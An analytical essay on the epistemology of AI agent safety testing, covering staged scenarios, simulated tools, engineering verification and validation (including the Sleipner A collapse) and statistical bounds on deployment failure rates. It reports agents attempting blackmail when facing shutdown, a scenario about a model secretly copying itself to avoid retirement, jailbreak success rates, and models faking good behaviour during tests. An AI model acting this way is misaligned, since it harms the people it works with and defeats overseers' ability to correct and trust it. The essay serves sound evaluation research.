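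Sjölin Wirling considers two replies. The first is that credibility in models differs from credibility in fiction, and does indicate what is possible. But the comparison with fiction was the reason for thinking that people can recognise credibility, so anyone who makes this reply loses that reason.

The other reply is that a judgement of credibility counts only if the person making it has the right background knowledge. She then asks what that knowledge is and how people acquire it. Knowledge of the laws of nature isn't enough, because Schelling's model was meant to show more than that the laws of physics permit segregation among tolerant people. The social sciences have few laws of their own, and those have exceptions. The defender of credibility can't require an accepted theory of segregation either, since the account is supposed to explain how models can be useful without one.

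But if background knowledge is what makes a judgement of credibility reliable, that knowledge seems to provide all the justification, and the model none. Anyone who knew enough about cities to judge Schelling's assumptions credible would apparently already know that tolerant people can end up segregated.

But people don't see everything that follows from what they know. Someone could accept that residents have mild preferences about their neighbours, and that they move when they are unhappy, without suspecting that the result would be sharply separated blocks. Grüne-Yanoff holds that people can learn from a model when it justifies changing their confidence in a hypothesis about the world. Schelling's model does this for anyone who had not worked out the consequence. Background knowledge supports the assumptions, and the model shows what they lead to. The puzzle does set a limit, however,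 because working out the consequences of a doubtful assumption doesn't make it less doubtful.

### From horses to AI agents

Sjölin Wirling (2022), in *Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models*, proposes an account that depends less on imagination. It builds on Sónia Roca-Royes's view that people learn what is possible for one thing from what has actually happened to similar things. Suppose two horses called Clover and Milton have jumped a fence of 1.3 metres. Joey, a horse of the same breed and size, could then probably jump it too, even if he never has. Roca-Royes calls Clover an "epistemic counterpart" of Joey. Which similarities matter depends on the question. Clover, a mare, has had a foal, but that does not show that Joey, a stallion, could have one. Sjölin Wirling suggests that when scientists can't find a suitable counterpart, they can build a model to serve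 as one.

This account suits staged tests of AI agents. Schelling had to use coins to represent people, but the testers run the real AI model, so only the situation is a stand-in. They have to show that a situation similar in the relevant respects could arise in deployment.

The older accounts differ in how much they help with this. Testers can apply universality by rewording the instructions, renaming the company or changing the order of the emails, then checking whether the behaviour persists. They can't assume that it will. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite several studies in which language models changed their answers markedly after small changes in wording, including some that didn't affect the meaning.

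Credibility is a less reliable guide. An engineer may find a script convincing because it is well written, even if it rests on a combination of permissions that no company would grant. Records of real incidents and real configurations would be better evidence. Physical conceivability is the least useful test, since nearly every script would pass it.

### Blackmail as a counterexample and as a rate

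If a model attempts blackmail in even one staged run, a vendor's claim that it would never blackmail anyone is false, whether the rate is 1% or 96%. The narrower claim that the model would never do so in any situation it could meet in deployment also fails if a deployed agent could learn of its own shutdown while it has access to something an employee wants to keep secret. Many companies give agents access to email, so it would be hard to argue that this could never happen.

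The test alone cannot show how often the agent would resort to blackmail in ordinary use. Let *q* be the proportion of real tasks that put the agent in a situation like the staged one, and *b* the rate at which it resorts to blackmail there. Such situations contribute *q* × *b* to the overall rate. The test can estimate *b* but not *q*, because the testers created the situation on purpose. Consider a company that runs 50,000 tasks a day with an agent for which *b* is 0.96. It should expect one case of blackmail about every 208 days if *q* is one in ten million, but nearly five a day if *q* is one in 10,000.

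Even if the company knew *q*, it could calculate only a minimum for the overall rate of blackmail, since the agent might also blackmail someone in situations that nobody has staged. Also, "up to 96%" gives only the highest result, and most results may have been lower.

### Does it matter that the scenario is contrived?

Critics can object that researchers control too much of a staged scenario. The researchers decide which facts the agent sees, and they can place the threat and the secret close together and leave out harmless responses that a real office would offer. A language model also learns from a great deal of fiction, so it may continue a story about a threatened machine in the way such stories usually go. The test result would then reflect the script more than how the agent behaves at work.

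This seems to be a sound objection to reading 96% as a rate, but a much weaker one to using the study as a counterexample. Even if an agent sends a blackmail email because its situation resembles a thriller, it has still sent the email, and some real situations also resemble thrillers.

People also set up artificial situations for deployed systems. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point to jailbreaks, which are inputs that attackers write to make a model do what its developers trained it not to do. They cite one method that gradually escalates a conversation and succeeded in 56% of attempts against GPT-4. A later method averaged over 80% within ten rounds against models such as GPT-4o. Newer models may resist these particular methods, but a vendor that offers its agent to the public can't assume that nobody will set up the kinds of situations that testers do.

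The objection is stronger when the script leaves the agent no other option, or when its instructions effectively request the harmful act. The result then resembles the trivial cases that Gyenis sets aside, where the assumptions already contain the conclusion.

Testers can find out how far this applies to their own script. According to Sugden, economic theorists often strip a model down to its simplest form to see which assumptions its result depends on. Testers could remove only the threat of shutdown, give the agent a legitimate way to object, or place the crucial email among two hundred others. If the blackmail stops once the email is harder to find, the original result depended heavily on how prominent the email was. If it continues through all these changes, the objection that the scenario is contrived is much weaker.

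### Asking a model what it would do

The agents in the blackmail study could take actions. Many safety tests instead describe a situation to a language model and ask it to judge an action or say how it would behave. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call these questionnaire-style assessments. In an example from TrustLLM, a widely cited benchmark, the model plays a babysitter who can either expose the child to something potentially lethal or keep the child safe and entertained, as the parents instructed.

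Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a language model's answers to questionnaires are unlikely to represent what an agent based on the same model would do. An agent consists of a language model inside a scaffold, also called a harness. Anyone who uses questionnaires to judge agents assumes that the model would behave inside a scaffold as its answers suggest. Differences in the inputs, the outputs, the interaction with the environment and the internal processing count against this assumption.

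They illustrate the difference in inputs with a model that works inside an AI company. The questionnaire states that the company will retire the model tomorrow in favour of a version with more safety training, and that the model could secretly copy itself. It then asks whether the model would do so. An agent in the same position would get much messier inputs. It would see colleagues arranging lunch, the fire safety policy open in a document viewer, and a cheerful email that mentions tomorrow's update in passing, but nobody would tell it that it could copy itself.

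The agent's outputs would also differ, because it would have to do the copying through many small commands, each of which might look harmless, instead of answering yes or no. It would see the result of each command and could change its plan. The scaffold would prompt it to plan and give it a memory, which affects how it processes the commands and their results.

A questionnaire also relies on the model to report accurately how it would behave. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt such reports because language models generally respond differently to a jailbreak than to a question about what they would do if they received one.

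The empirical evidence is uneven, and some of it shows only that scaffolds make models more capable. For example, one simple scaffold raised a model's success rate on a number puzzle called Game of 24 from about 7% to as much as 74%. An improvement at arithmetic does not imply a change in a model's tendency to choose harmful actions.

Other studies they cite are more relevant. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models that usually refuse harmful requests in a chat often carry them out as agents, even without a jailbreak, and Kumar and colleagues found something similar for agents that use a web browser. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a misaligned model standard training based on human feedback. It then behaved well in chat tests but not in tasks where it acted as an agent.

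Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that the evidence is preliminary and that whether answers carry over to agents is an open empirical question. Still, the evidence seems enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who uses a good questionnaire score to argue that an agent is safe. But the answers can still be useful. If a model answers that it would copy itself, its developers have a reason to investigate, even if the answer is a poor prediction.

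### Tests with simulated tools

The argument applies much less to a test in which an agent uses simulated tools. Suppose the maintenance agent works in a simulator where another AI model writes the servers' replies. The agent issues commands rather than predicting what it would do. It chooses each command freely, sees the reply and can change course. If the testers use the harness that the company will release, the prompts and memory are also the same. With effort, the testers can make the inputs as cluttered as those on a live server. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young themselves regard tests that use scaffolds, including the blackmail study, as substantially better than questionnaires.

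A test of a model in one harness may still not predict its behaviour in another, and outside developers can put the model into harnesses of their own. This matters more to a company that sells access to a model than to one that deploys a single agent in a fixed configuration.

The simulated replies are a problem for both, because an unrealistic reply can lead the agent into situations it would never reach on a live server. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite evidence that language models make more mistakes once their earlier responses contain errors, so a simulator that provokes an early mistake might make the agent look worse than it is. A simulator could also make the agent look better than it is, for instance by stating a fact that the agent would have to work out for itself on a live server.

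Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young conclude that even tests with scaffolds have not yet been shown to have construct validity, meaning that they measure what they are supposed to measure. In psychology, for example, a questionnaire about extraversion has construct validity only if people who score highly on it behave in an extraverted way in real life.

For AI agents, they propose checking a test against "model organisms", systems that researchers have deliberately trained to have a particular fault. The maintenance company could train a version of its agent to delete unfamiliar files whenever the disk is nearly full, then run it on the same 10,000 simulated tasks. If this version also finished with a clean record, the original agent's clean record would be almost no evidence that it lacks that fault. If the test reliably caught the fault in several harnesses and many kinds of task, the company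 would have some reason to believe that the test detects careless deletion.

It would have less reason to believe that the test detects faults unlike the one it trained into the model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also note that the method does not deal with models that fake good behaviour, a growing concern as models get better at recognising tests.

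## How scientists and engineers justify conclusions from simulations

Scientists began using computer simulation soon after the Second World War, at first in meteorology and nuclear physics. Since then, scientists and engineers have developed procedures for deciding when to trust a simulated result, and philosophers have argued about what those procedures can justify. Most of the procedures came from work on physical systems with well-understood equations. Simulations of servers, websites and customers lack such equations, so this section first examines how much the procedures depend on them.

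### How long to wait before touching a hot battery

Suppose a battery pack has overheated to 80°C in a room at 20°C. Technicians may handle it once it has cooled below 40°C, and engineers run a simulation to check whether ten minutes is long enough. Errors can enter at every stage between the physics and the decision.

The engineers start from a theory, Newton's law of cooling, under which an object loses heat at a rate proportional to the difference between its temperature and that of its surroundings. The law covers only heat loss, so it is the wrong theory if a damaged cell is still producing heat.

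To get an equation, they treat the pack as having a single temperature T:

dT/dt = −k(T − 20)

Here t is the time in minutes, and k measures how quickly the pack cools. Real packs are hotter in the middle than at the surface, so the equation can be wrong even where the law holds.

A computer usually solves such equations in steps, which engineers call discretisation. The simplest method assumes that the pack cools throughout each step at the rate it had at the beginning. In fact the rate falls as the pack cools, so the method exaggerates the cooling, and longer steps exaggerate it more. With k = 0.1, the results are:

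| Length of step | Simulated temperature after ten minutes |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20.0°C |
| 5 minutes | 35.0°C |
| 2 minutes | 39.7°C |
| 1 minute | 40.9°C |
| 0.1 minutes | 42.0°C |
| Exact solution | 42.1°C |

The simulation with time steps of two minutes or more predicts that the pack is cool enough to handle, although the pack is still too hot according to the engineers' own equation.

The code can also be wrong, for example if a programmer enters k per hour instead of per minute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even correct code can give different results on a different machine or with a different compiler (the program that translates code into machine instructions).

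The engineers next calibrate the simulation by adjusting k until the output matches measurements. If a fan was running when they took the measurements, k will be too high for a room without one. They can then misread the output, for instance by mistaking the average temperature over the ten minutes for the final temperature. They can also apply the result too broadly, such as to another type of battery or to a room at 35°C.

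### Verification, validation and calibration

In verification, engineers check the discretisation and the code. They check that the program carries out the intended algorithm (code verification) and that its output is close to the true solution of the equations (solution verification). For the battery, they can compare the output with the exact solution. Most simulations have no exact solution, so engineers shorten the steps and see whether the results stop changing much. In the table, the change from 39.7 to 40.9 would be a sign that two-minute steps are too long.

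Validation checks a simulation's theory and equations by comparing its output with observations. If engineers have few observations of the whole system, they can test its parts separately.

Calibration can hide the errors that verification and validation are supposed to find. Suppose the engineers use five-minute steps and adjust k until the simulation matches a thermometer reading of 56.4°C after five minutes. They get k = 0.079, although the true value is 0.1. The simulation then correctly gives 42.1°C after ten minutes, because the error in k exactly cancels the error from the long steps. If a colleague improves the program by using one-minute steps but keeps the same k, the ten-minute prediction worsens to 46.4°C.

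For the same reason, the data used to tune a model can't validate it. The engineers adjusted the simulation until it matched the five-minute reading, so it would match even if other things in the model were wrong. The usual remedy is to tune the model on part of the data and test it on the rest. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, report that when hydrologists do this, the model almost always fails to match the second part and needs more tuning, so the second part ends up being used for tuning too. They suggest calling the result "forced empirical adequacy" instead of verification.

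The maintenance company could easily make the same mistake. Its engineers might adjust the simulated servers until their error messages match the March logs, then compare the simulated messages with the April logs. If those don't match and the engineers adjust the simulator again, they need the May logs for an independent test.

### Why Oreskes and colleagues think verification is impossible

Oreskes and colleagues were writing when governments wanted to use models to show that buried nuclear waste, such as the waste planned for Yucca Mountain in Nevada, would stay safely in place. They argue that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system, because natural systems are open. A statement can be proven true only in a closed system, where every component is independently known to be correct.

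Their everyday example is a promise to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but the speaker is out because her mother has died. The promise was sincere but left out circumstances nobody had thought to list. Finding her at home would not prove that it was raining either, because she might have stayed in to work on a sunny day. Likewise, a model may match the observations for the wrong reasons. More than one model can produce the same output, and two errors can cancel out unnoticed, as they did with the battery.

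They add that a model can fit all the existing data and still go wrong later. For the battery, k = 0.10 and k = 0.12 give temperatures only about 1°C apart after one minute, a difference a cheap thermometer might not detect. After ten minutes they give 42.1°C and 38.1°C, on opposite sides of the safety limit. Models of nuclear waste have to predict thousands of years ahead rather than ten minutes.

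Part of this disagreement is about words. Oreskes and colleagues take "verify" to mean "establish the truth of", while engineers usually mean only that the program solves its equations accurately. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found the ecological literature just as confused, with some authors calling validation essential and others calling it impossible. But the system being modelled remains open whichever definition is used. Oreskes and colleagues instead propose confirmation, which comes in degrees. The more numerous and varied the observations a model matches, the more probable it is that the model is sound. Confirmation seems the right standard for a safety claim too, although it gives no simple point at which to stop testing.

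### Winsberg, and the reply that nothing is new

The philosopher Eric Winsberg describes inferences from simulations as downward, motley and autonomous. They are downward because modellers begin with an accepted theory, which lends support to the results. They are motley because the results also depend on approximations, programming tricks and sometimes assumptions that contradict the theory. They are autonomous because modellers can't rely entirely on comparison with observations, which are often scarce. Winsberg concludes that simulations need their own epistemology (an account of how beliefs are justified).

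Frigg and Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, accept much of this description but deny that it is new. Physicists used simplified models with fudge factors long before they had computers. The liquid drop model, for example, treats an atomic nucleus as a drop of fluid and can be worked through with pencil and paper. In their view, two familiar questions remain. One is whether the model suits its target, which is a question about modelling in general. The other is whether the computer has solved the equations correctly, which is a question for mathematicians.

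Winsberg replies that these questions can't always be separated. Modellers sometimes choose equations partly to offset discretisation errors, so neither the equations nor the method of solving them is right on its own. The battery with k = 0.079 is a small example. The parts of such a simulation have only been shown to work together, which matters much more for safety than whether the problem is philosophically new. An engineer who replaces one part, even with a better one, has to validate the whole simulation again.

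### Simulations compared with experiments

Some philosophers have tried to justify simulations by classing them as experiments. Stephen Norton and Frederick Suppe argued in 2001 that a valid simulation is literally an experiment. In their account, a simulation is valid when certain formal relations hold between the physical system, the model and the computer running the program. The computer can then serve as an instrument for detecting real phenomena. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that hardly any real simulation meets these conditions, because most idealise and approximate far too much.

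Others think experiments have an advantage. Mary Morgan argued that an experiment can surprise researchers in a way a simulation can't. Emily Parke answered that simulations regularly surprise researchers, who can't foresee everything that follows from their assumptions and often use code other people wrote. Adrian Currie defended a narrower version of Morgan's claim, that experiments produce a distinctive kind of surprise by bringing theory into contact with the world. This seems right, because engineers who are surprised by the maintenance company's simulated servers learn only about their own code.

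Experiments are not always better evidence than simulations, because experimenters often study stand-ins too, like a chemist who tests a sample of river water. Wendy Parker argues that both methods depend on whether the stand-in resembles the target in the relevant respects. A good simulation of the solar system represents the planets' orbits better than any experiment could.

Parker has also proposed a stricter way of testing simulations, based on Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test. A result passes a severe test of a hypothesis only if the simulation would have been unlikely to give that result if the hypothesis were false. Parker complains that too much evaluation consists of placing the output next to the observations and noting that they look alike. The battery's temperature after one minute is a weak test because the right and wrong values of k would both pass, but its temperature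 after ten minutes is a severe test if the thermometer is accurate to within about a degree.

Even a severe test of a model must be relevant to how the model will be used. Parker holds that modellers should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, not whether it is good in general. A model that can rank two batteries by how fast they cool may be useless for deciding when one is cool enough to pick up.

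### The sinking of Sleipner A

On 23 August 1991, engineers in a fjord near Stavanger were lowering the concrete base of Sleipner A, a North Sea gas platform, so that they could fit its deck. Water poured into one of the shafts, and the base sank within 18 minutes, breaking up on the way down. Nobody was hurt, but *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the total economic loss at about $700 million.

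The base was a cluster of 24 hollow cells. Between neighbouring cells were small triangular spaces called tricells, which were open to the sea at the top. As the base went down, water filled the tricells and pressed outwards on their walls. Thicker walls would have been stronger but heavier, and the structure had to float, so its designers worked with low margins of safety.

Engineers calculated the forces on the Sleipner platform by the finite element method, which divides a structure into small pieces, 23,000 in this case, and solves the equations approximately for each. Statoil, the Norwegian state oil company that had ordered the platform, investigated its loss and found that the calculated shear forces in the area that failed were only 53% of the correct values, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *STATOIL CITES DESIGN ERRORS IN SLEIPNER STRUCTURE LOSS* (1991). (Shear is the force that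 tends to make one part of a wall slide past the next.) SINTEF, the research institute that advised the investigation, gives the same figure as an underestimate of 47%. Later accounts differ slightly. *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), from NAFEMS, an association of engineers who use simulation, gives "some 45%", and Wackers's *Resonating Cultures* (2004) gives 43%. The 47% figure is better sourced because it comes from the investigation itself.

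Anyone could have checked the shear without a computer. NAFEMS shows that it follows exactly from the balance of forces, because each end of an evenly loaded wall carries half the load. The figures in its simplified tricell correspond to a wall 5 metres across. Under 65 metres of water, the pressure is about 65 tonnes per square metre, so a strip of wall one metre high carries 325 tonnes, or about 163 tonnes at each end. A program that returned 53% of the correct shear would report 86 tonnes at each end.

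The designers had made the pieces in this area too few and too irregular. Wackers traces part of the problem to a change meant to save weight. The designers filled in the sharp corners of the tricells, which shortened the walls between them and reduced the number of pieces across each wall from six to four. The way forces were calculated from the results may have added to the error. When NAFEMS calculated the forces on its simplified tricell by adding up the stresses across the wall, coarse meshes (those with few, large pieces) could give a shear force in the wrong direction. The forces at the corners of the pieces in the same runs gave the exact shear. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) recommends more robust ways of calculating such totals.

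The simulation was only partly at fault. Collins and colleagues measure the wall's strength by the height of water it could withstand. It had to carry 70 metres safely, so with a safety factor of 1.5 it should not have failed below 105 metres. It failed at about 65. Under the design rules of the time, which Norway had adopted in 1977, it would have failed only at 120 metres. If that calculation used the correct shear force, as seems likely, the wall would have passed the rules even without the error in the simulation. Statoil likewise concluded that correct forces alone would not have produced a safe design, because the joint between the walls needed a separate detailed analysis.

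The errors also affected which parts of the structure engineers checked by hand. The software tested several thousand places under several hundred loads and selected the critical ones for engineers to examine. It underestimated the force on the ends of the tricell walls and overestimated their strength, so it did not select them. A company that reads only the simulated sessions its software marks as suspicious could likewise miss failures that the software misjudges.

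Wackers disputes that the designers made a "fundamental error" and argues that they broke no rule. The angles of the irregular pieces were off by 13 and 26 degrees, and the handbook allowed up to 45. Similar pieces had passed review on an earlier platform, and the team corrected some of the other irregular pieces after an outside reviewer raised concerns. Wackers argues persuasively that each decision looked reasonable at the time. But the team approved a number that simple arithmetic would have shown to be far too low, and Statoil noted that the engineers had made few independent evaluations of the results.

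Sleipner also bears on a philosophical argument about trust in simulations. Claus Beisbart argues that people may reasonably rely on simulations much as they rely on their senses or on what others tell them. John Symons and Ramón Alvarado reply that trust in experts and their methods does not automatically extend to the simulations they build. Norwegian Contractors, the firm that built Sleipner A, had completed eleven similar bases without losing one. For Sleipner A, it ran the main structural analysis itself for the first time, used different software, and made the walls thinner. Its record was good evidence of its engineers' skill but much weaker evidence that this calculation was correct.

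The engineers designed the replacement using hand-calculation methods from the slide-rule era, and they had built most of it by the time new computer results arrived.

### When agreement among models is evidence

After the accident, SINTEF repeated the calculation with different software and got much higher forces. The builder also commissioned full-scale tests of eight sections, which confirmed the cause, according to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018). Collins and colleagues used a model of reinforced concrete based on years of laboratory experiments, and their first run predicted failure at 62 metres. They already knew that the real wall had failed at about 65 metres, so the match is weaker evidence than a forecast would have been. But they report no tuning, and the three lines of evidence had different weaknesses.

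The agreement before the accident was much weaker evidence. The builder's internal reviewers, an outside firm and Statoil's team had all accepted the irregular pieces in the tricells. They judged the same calculation by similar standards, so a flaw in those standards would mislead them all.

In 1966, the biologist Richard Levins argued that if models with different simplifications lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one of the simplifications. This reasoning works only if the models could have disagreed. Suppose three teams check a design that is in fact unsafe, and each team's model has a 20% chance of missing the problem. If the errors are independent, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that all three rely on the same false assumption, which hides the problem completely. The chance that they all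 miss it rises to about 10.7%, and adding more models with that assumption could not bring it below 10%.

Agreement between models is therefore not evidence for any assumption they all share. Three simulators of the maintenance company's servers may differ in their code, but if their programmers all relied on the same faulty documentation about staging volumes, all three will show a fatal deletion as harmless. The same problem arises when models are tuned to the same data. A second simulator is useful only if it differs from the first in the respect the company is worried about. A single test on a real volume would often be better.

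### Scaling the evidence to the consequences

Engineers can't check everything, so some industries have standards for how much checking a simulation needs. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published one for medical devices, V&V 40, in 2018. Engineers first state the question they want to answer and the "context of use", meaning the simulation's exact role in answering it. They then assess the model risk, which is the possibility that the simulation will lead to a wrong decision and harm someone. This risk depends on how much influence the simulation has compared with other evidence, and on how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. Slides by the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, show consequences that range from inconvenience for the patient to serious injury or death. A higher model risk requires stronger evidence that the simulation is credible.

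Engineers use simulations of blood flowing through an artificial heart valve to predict clotting. If such a simulation replaces a laboratory test, an error could kill a patient, so the engineers need detailed verification and close agreement with measurements. If it only helps them choose which of five designs to test in the laboratory, they can accept much weaker evidence. IMAG Wiki slides on the standard say that engineers who can't obtain the planned evidence may need to redefine the context of use. In other words, they can give the simulation a smaller role rather than accept weaker evidence for the original one.

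NASA adopted a comparable standard, NASA-STD-7009, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. During that flight, engineers estimated the damage from a piece of insulating foam with a program whose test data came from far smaller pieces. In the 2008 version of the standard, analysts rate a simulation from 0 to 4 on eight factors, including verification, validation, the quality of the input data and the record of earlier use. They also have to tell decision-makers when they have used a model outside the range where it is known to work. V&V 40 addresses the same problem under the term "applicability". Engineers have to explain why a match between the model and laboratory tests is relevant to the conditions in which the model will be used, and even a perfect match counts for little if they can't.

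By these standards, the maintenance company's 10,000 simulated tasks need very strong support if they are the only evidence for giving the agent access to live databases without backups. They need less support if the company keeps tested backups and a person approves every deletion. The standards are sensible, but they only determine how much evidence to collect. The builders of Sleipner A had formal and expensive quality procedures that did not catch the error.

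### Simulating users, websites and companies

Both the theory and the standards are harder to apply when a simulator has to represent people or organisations. The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) covers only models based on physics, known mechanisms or other first principles. *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, 2024) says that V&V 40 implicitly assumes engineers will validate a model against well-controlled bench tests planned in advance. Engineers have no such test for a company and no equation for what a customer will type next.

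Winsberg's "downward" support is therefore unavailable, because there is no established theory to start from. Parker raised this objection to his account, which she thought fitted the physical sciences better than the social sciences. Solution verification doesn't apply either, since there is no true solution for the output to approach. Programmers can still verify the code, for example by checking that a simulated shop refuses expired cards as intended. But the justification for conclusions drawn from the simulation depends almost entirely on validation.

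Social scientists who simulate many individuals with simple rules often validate their models by reproducing a familiar pattern. But Schelling's grid model of segregation ends up fully segregated whether residents' preferences for their own group are strong or mild, so a match with a segregated city doesn't reveal which preferences its residents have. OpenAI checked its simulated coding sessions by having a model try to tell them from real ones. This check has a similar weakness, because sessions that look real may still get the consequences of a rare command wrong. A more severe test would use incidents from live servers that the simulator's programmers had never seen, and check whether the same commands cause the same damage in the simulator.

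Giuseppe Primiero suggests that for some simulations of this kind, modellers should define validation as comparison with an intended system instead of an existing one. That may suit a designer exploring how a new market could work, but it doesn't help support a safety claim, because a simulated company can match its designers' intentions perfectly without resembling any company where the agent will work.

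Websites and servers are an intermediate case. Their software follows exact rules that testers can copy, but their users are harder to copy and react to the agent. If customers discover that a support agent grants refunds to anyone who mentions a lawyer, many more of them will mention lawyers, and conversations from the previous year will no longer show how users behave. An agent approved with the help of simulated users can therefore make the data used to validate those simulated users outdated.

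The lack of equations matters most outside the range of the data. Engineers who have only measured the battery cooling in a 20°C room can use the law of cooling to calculate that in a 35°C room it will be at about 52°C after ten minutes. They have good reason to believe this because the law has held in many other cases. A company whose data all come from software firms has no such law to predict how hospital staff will use its maintenance agent. It can write a simulated nurse or have a language model play one, but it will need evidence from real hospitals to know whether the imitation is accurate.

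## From simulated passes to a failure rate in deployment

The maintenance agent completed 10,000 simulated tasks without an unauthorised deletion. To judge the risk, the company has to use that result to estimate an upper limit on the rate of unauthorised deletions in live tasks. The basic calculation is short, but it relies on several assumptions that are probably false, and dropping some of them changes the answer far more than running more simulations does.

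### The rule of three

Suppose the agent has the same chance p of wrongly deleting something in every task, and that the tasks are independent. A single task is clean with probability 1 − p, so n tasks are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The company looks for the largest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

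For 10,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.03%, or about 300 deletions in a million tasks. A company that runs 50,000 tasks a day could still face 15 deletions a day. To lower the limit to one deletion per 100,000 tasks, it would need 300,000 clean runs. Looser standards require far fewer runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing learned control policies, calculates that about 45 clean episodes are enough to show a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence.

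The 95% means that if the agent's true failure rate is above 0.03%, a test of this size will come out clean less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.03%, because that chance also depends on what the company believed beforehand. Kaur asks how much a clean record should shift belief between two rates. For the maintenance agent, a clean record is about 150 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%. But it is less than twice as likely at 0.005% as at 0.01%, so 10,000 clean runs barely help the company choose between those two.

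The formula also assumes that the company fixed the number of runs in advance. A company that keeps testing until it gets 10,000 clean runs in a row will eventually succeed with any agent that doesn't fail every time. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) presents an upper limit on the probability that the next input will reveal a failure nobody has seen yet. Testers can check this limit after every run, and the method controls the risk of stopping too early. It works for any mix of test inputs, as long as the next input comes from the same mix.

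If one of the 10,000 runs ends in a deletion, the limit rises to about 0.047%. If the engineers then correct the agent, they need new tasks to test it, just as they need new data to validate a simulator they have tuned.

### Missed deletions and repeated templates

Suppose the program that scans the logs catches only 80% of deletions. The clean record then puts an upper limit on 0.8p, the rate of deletions that the program would catch. If that limit is 0.03%, p is at most 0.0375%.

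That is a small change, but the company has to measure the 80% catch rate. It could plant 50 deletions in old logs and count how many the program finds. If the program finds 40, the true catch rate could still be as low as about 68%, which would raise the limit to 0.044%. The planted deletions also have to resemble the ones the agent would make. A program that searches for delete commands may find all of them and still miss every case where the agent overwrites a file with an empty one, and then no number of clean runs would limit the rate of those overwrites.

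Dependence between runs usually does more damage. If the engineers generated the 10,000 tasks from 40 templates, each template accounts for 250 tasks, and an agent that handles one of them well will probably handle the other 249 well too. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of tasks per template, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two tasks from the same template. With m = 250 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 25.9, so the 10,000 runs carry about as much information as 386 independent ones. The limit rises from 0.03% to about 0.8%. If every task from a template always had the same outcome, the company would have only 40 independent runs and a limit of about 7%. Kaur warns that the zero-failure formula gives only a rough guide when used with a reduced sample size, and recommends a statistical model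 that represents the correlation directly.

Published results often omit the information needed to make this correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports a test of 328 harmful prompts with five sampled responses to each. For four prompts, the model gave a response that was scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. That puts the share of such prompts between 0.33% and 3.09%. But the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, which is needed to estimate how often users would receive one. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) finds similar problems in an audit of zero and near-zero results that developers reported. OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic's counted tasks that the model had up to 30 attempts to solve, so neither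 is a count of independent trials. The audit also notes that "0%" without a total or a rounding rule may not mean zero. For example, 49 deletions in 10,000 tasks is 0% when rounded to the nearest whole number.

### Tasks the simulator never generates

Now suppose that 5% of live tasks are of a kind the simulator never generates, such as repairs to a type of database the programmers had not heard of. The simulated runs provide no information about these tasks, and in the worst case the agent deletes something in every one. Assuming again that the runs are independent and that the program catches every deletion, the limit is:

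0.95 × 0.03% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5.03%

Ten million more runs of the familiar kinds would bring it down to 5.00%. To reduce it further, the company could simulate the missing kind of task or keep the agent away from those databases.

The same reasoning applies to any difference between the test and deployment. Let Q(x) be the share of situation x in the test, P(x) its share in deployment, and h(x) the chance that the agent fails in it. The simulated failure rate is the sum of Q(x)h(x) over all situations, and the deployment rate is the sum of P(x)h(x). The deployment rate therefore exceeds the simulated rate by the sum of [P(x) − Q(x)]h(x).

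Since h(x) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when the agent always fails in situations that are more common in deployment than in the test, and never fails in the others. It then equals the sum of P(x) − Q(x) over the situations that are more common in deployment. Statisticians call this quantity the total variation distance between P and Q, or TV(P, Q). It is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. So in general:

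deployment rate ≤ simulated rate + TV(P, Q)

In the example with the unfamiliar databases, the distance is 5% if the simulator gets the proportions of the other tasks right. Without more information about where the agent fails, nobody can justify a tighter limit. Kaur gives an extreme case in which harm occurs only in situations that are almost absent from the test but make up almost all of deployment. A test with no failures then puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment.

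The inequality is hard to use because someone has to decide what counts as a situation. If x includes the full text of every log, no live task exactly matches a simulated one, and the distance is 1. If x is a broad category such as "disk full", the company can estimate the distance from its maintenance records. But the inequality also requires h(x) to be the same in the simulator and on live servers, and two tasks in a broad category can differ in ways that affect the agent. For example, a staging volume may hold live data on the real servers but not in the simulator.

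*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies statistical certificates for AI agents and says the main risk is that people will misuse them as unconditional safety claims. The certificates depend on assumptions about the model of the agent and about how results transfer, and the audits behind them do not test those assumptions.

### Correcting for a known difference in the mix

If the company knows how the two mixes differ, it can get a much tighter limit on the failure rate than it would by adding the total variation distance. Suppose 80% of the simulated tasks are log cleaning and 20% are database migrations, while in deployment the shares are 60% and 40%. The distance is 20%, so the inequality gives a limit of just over 20% even after a test with no failures.

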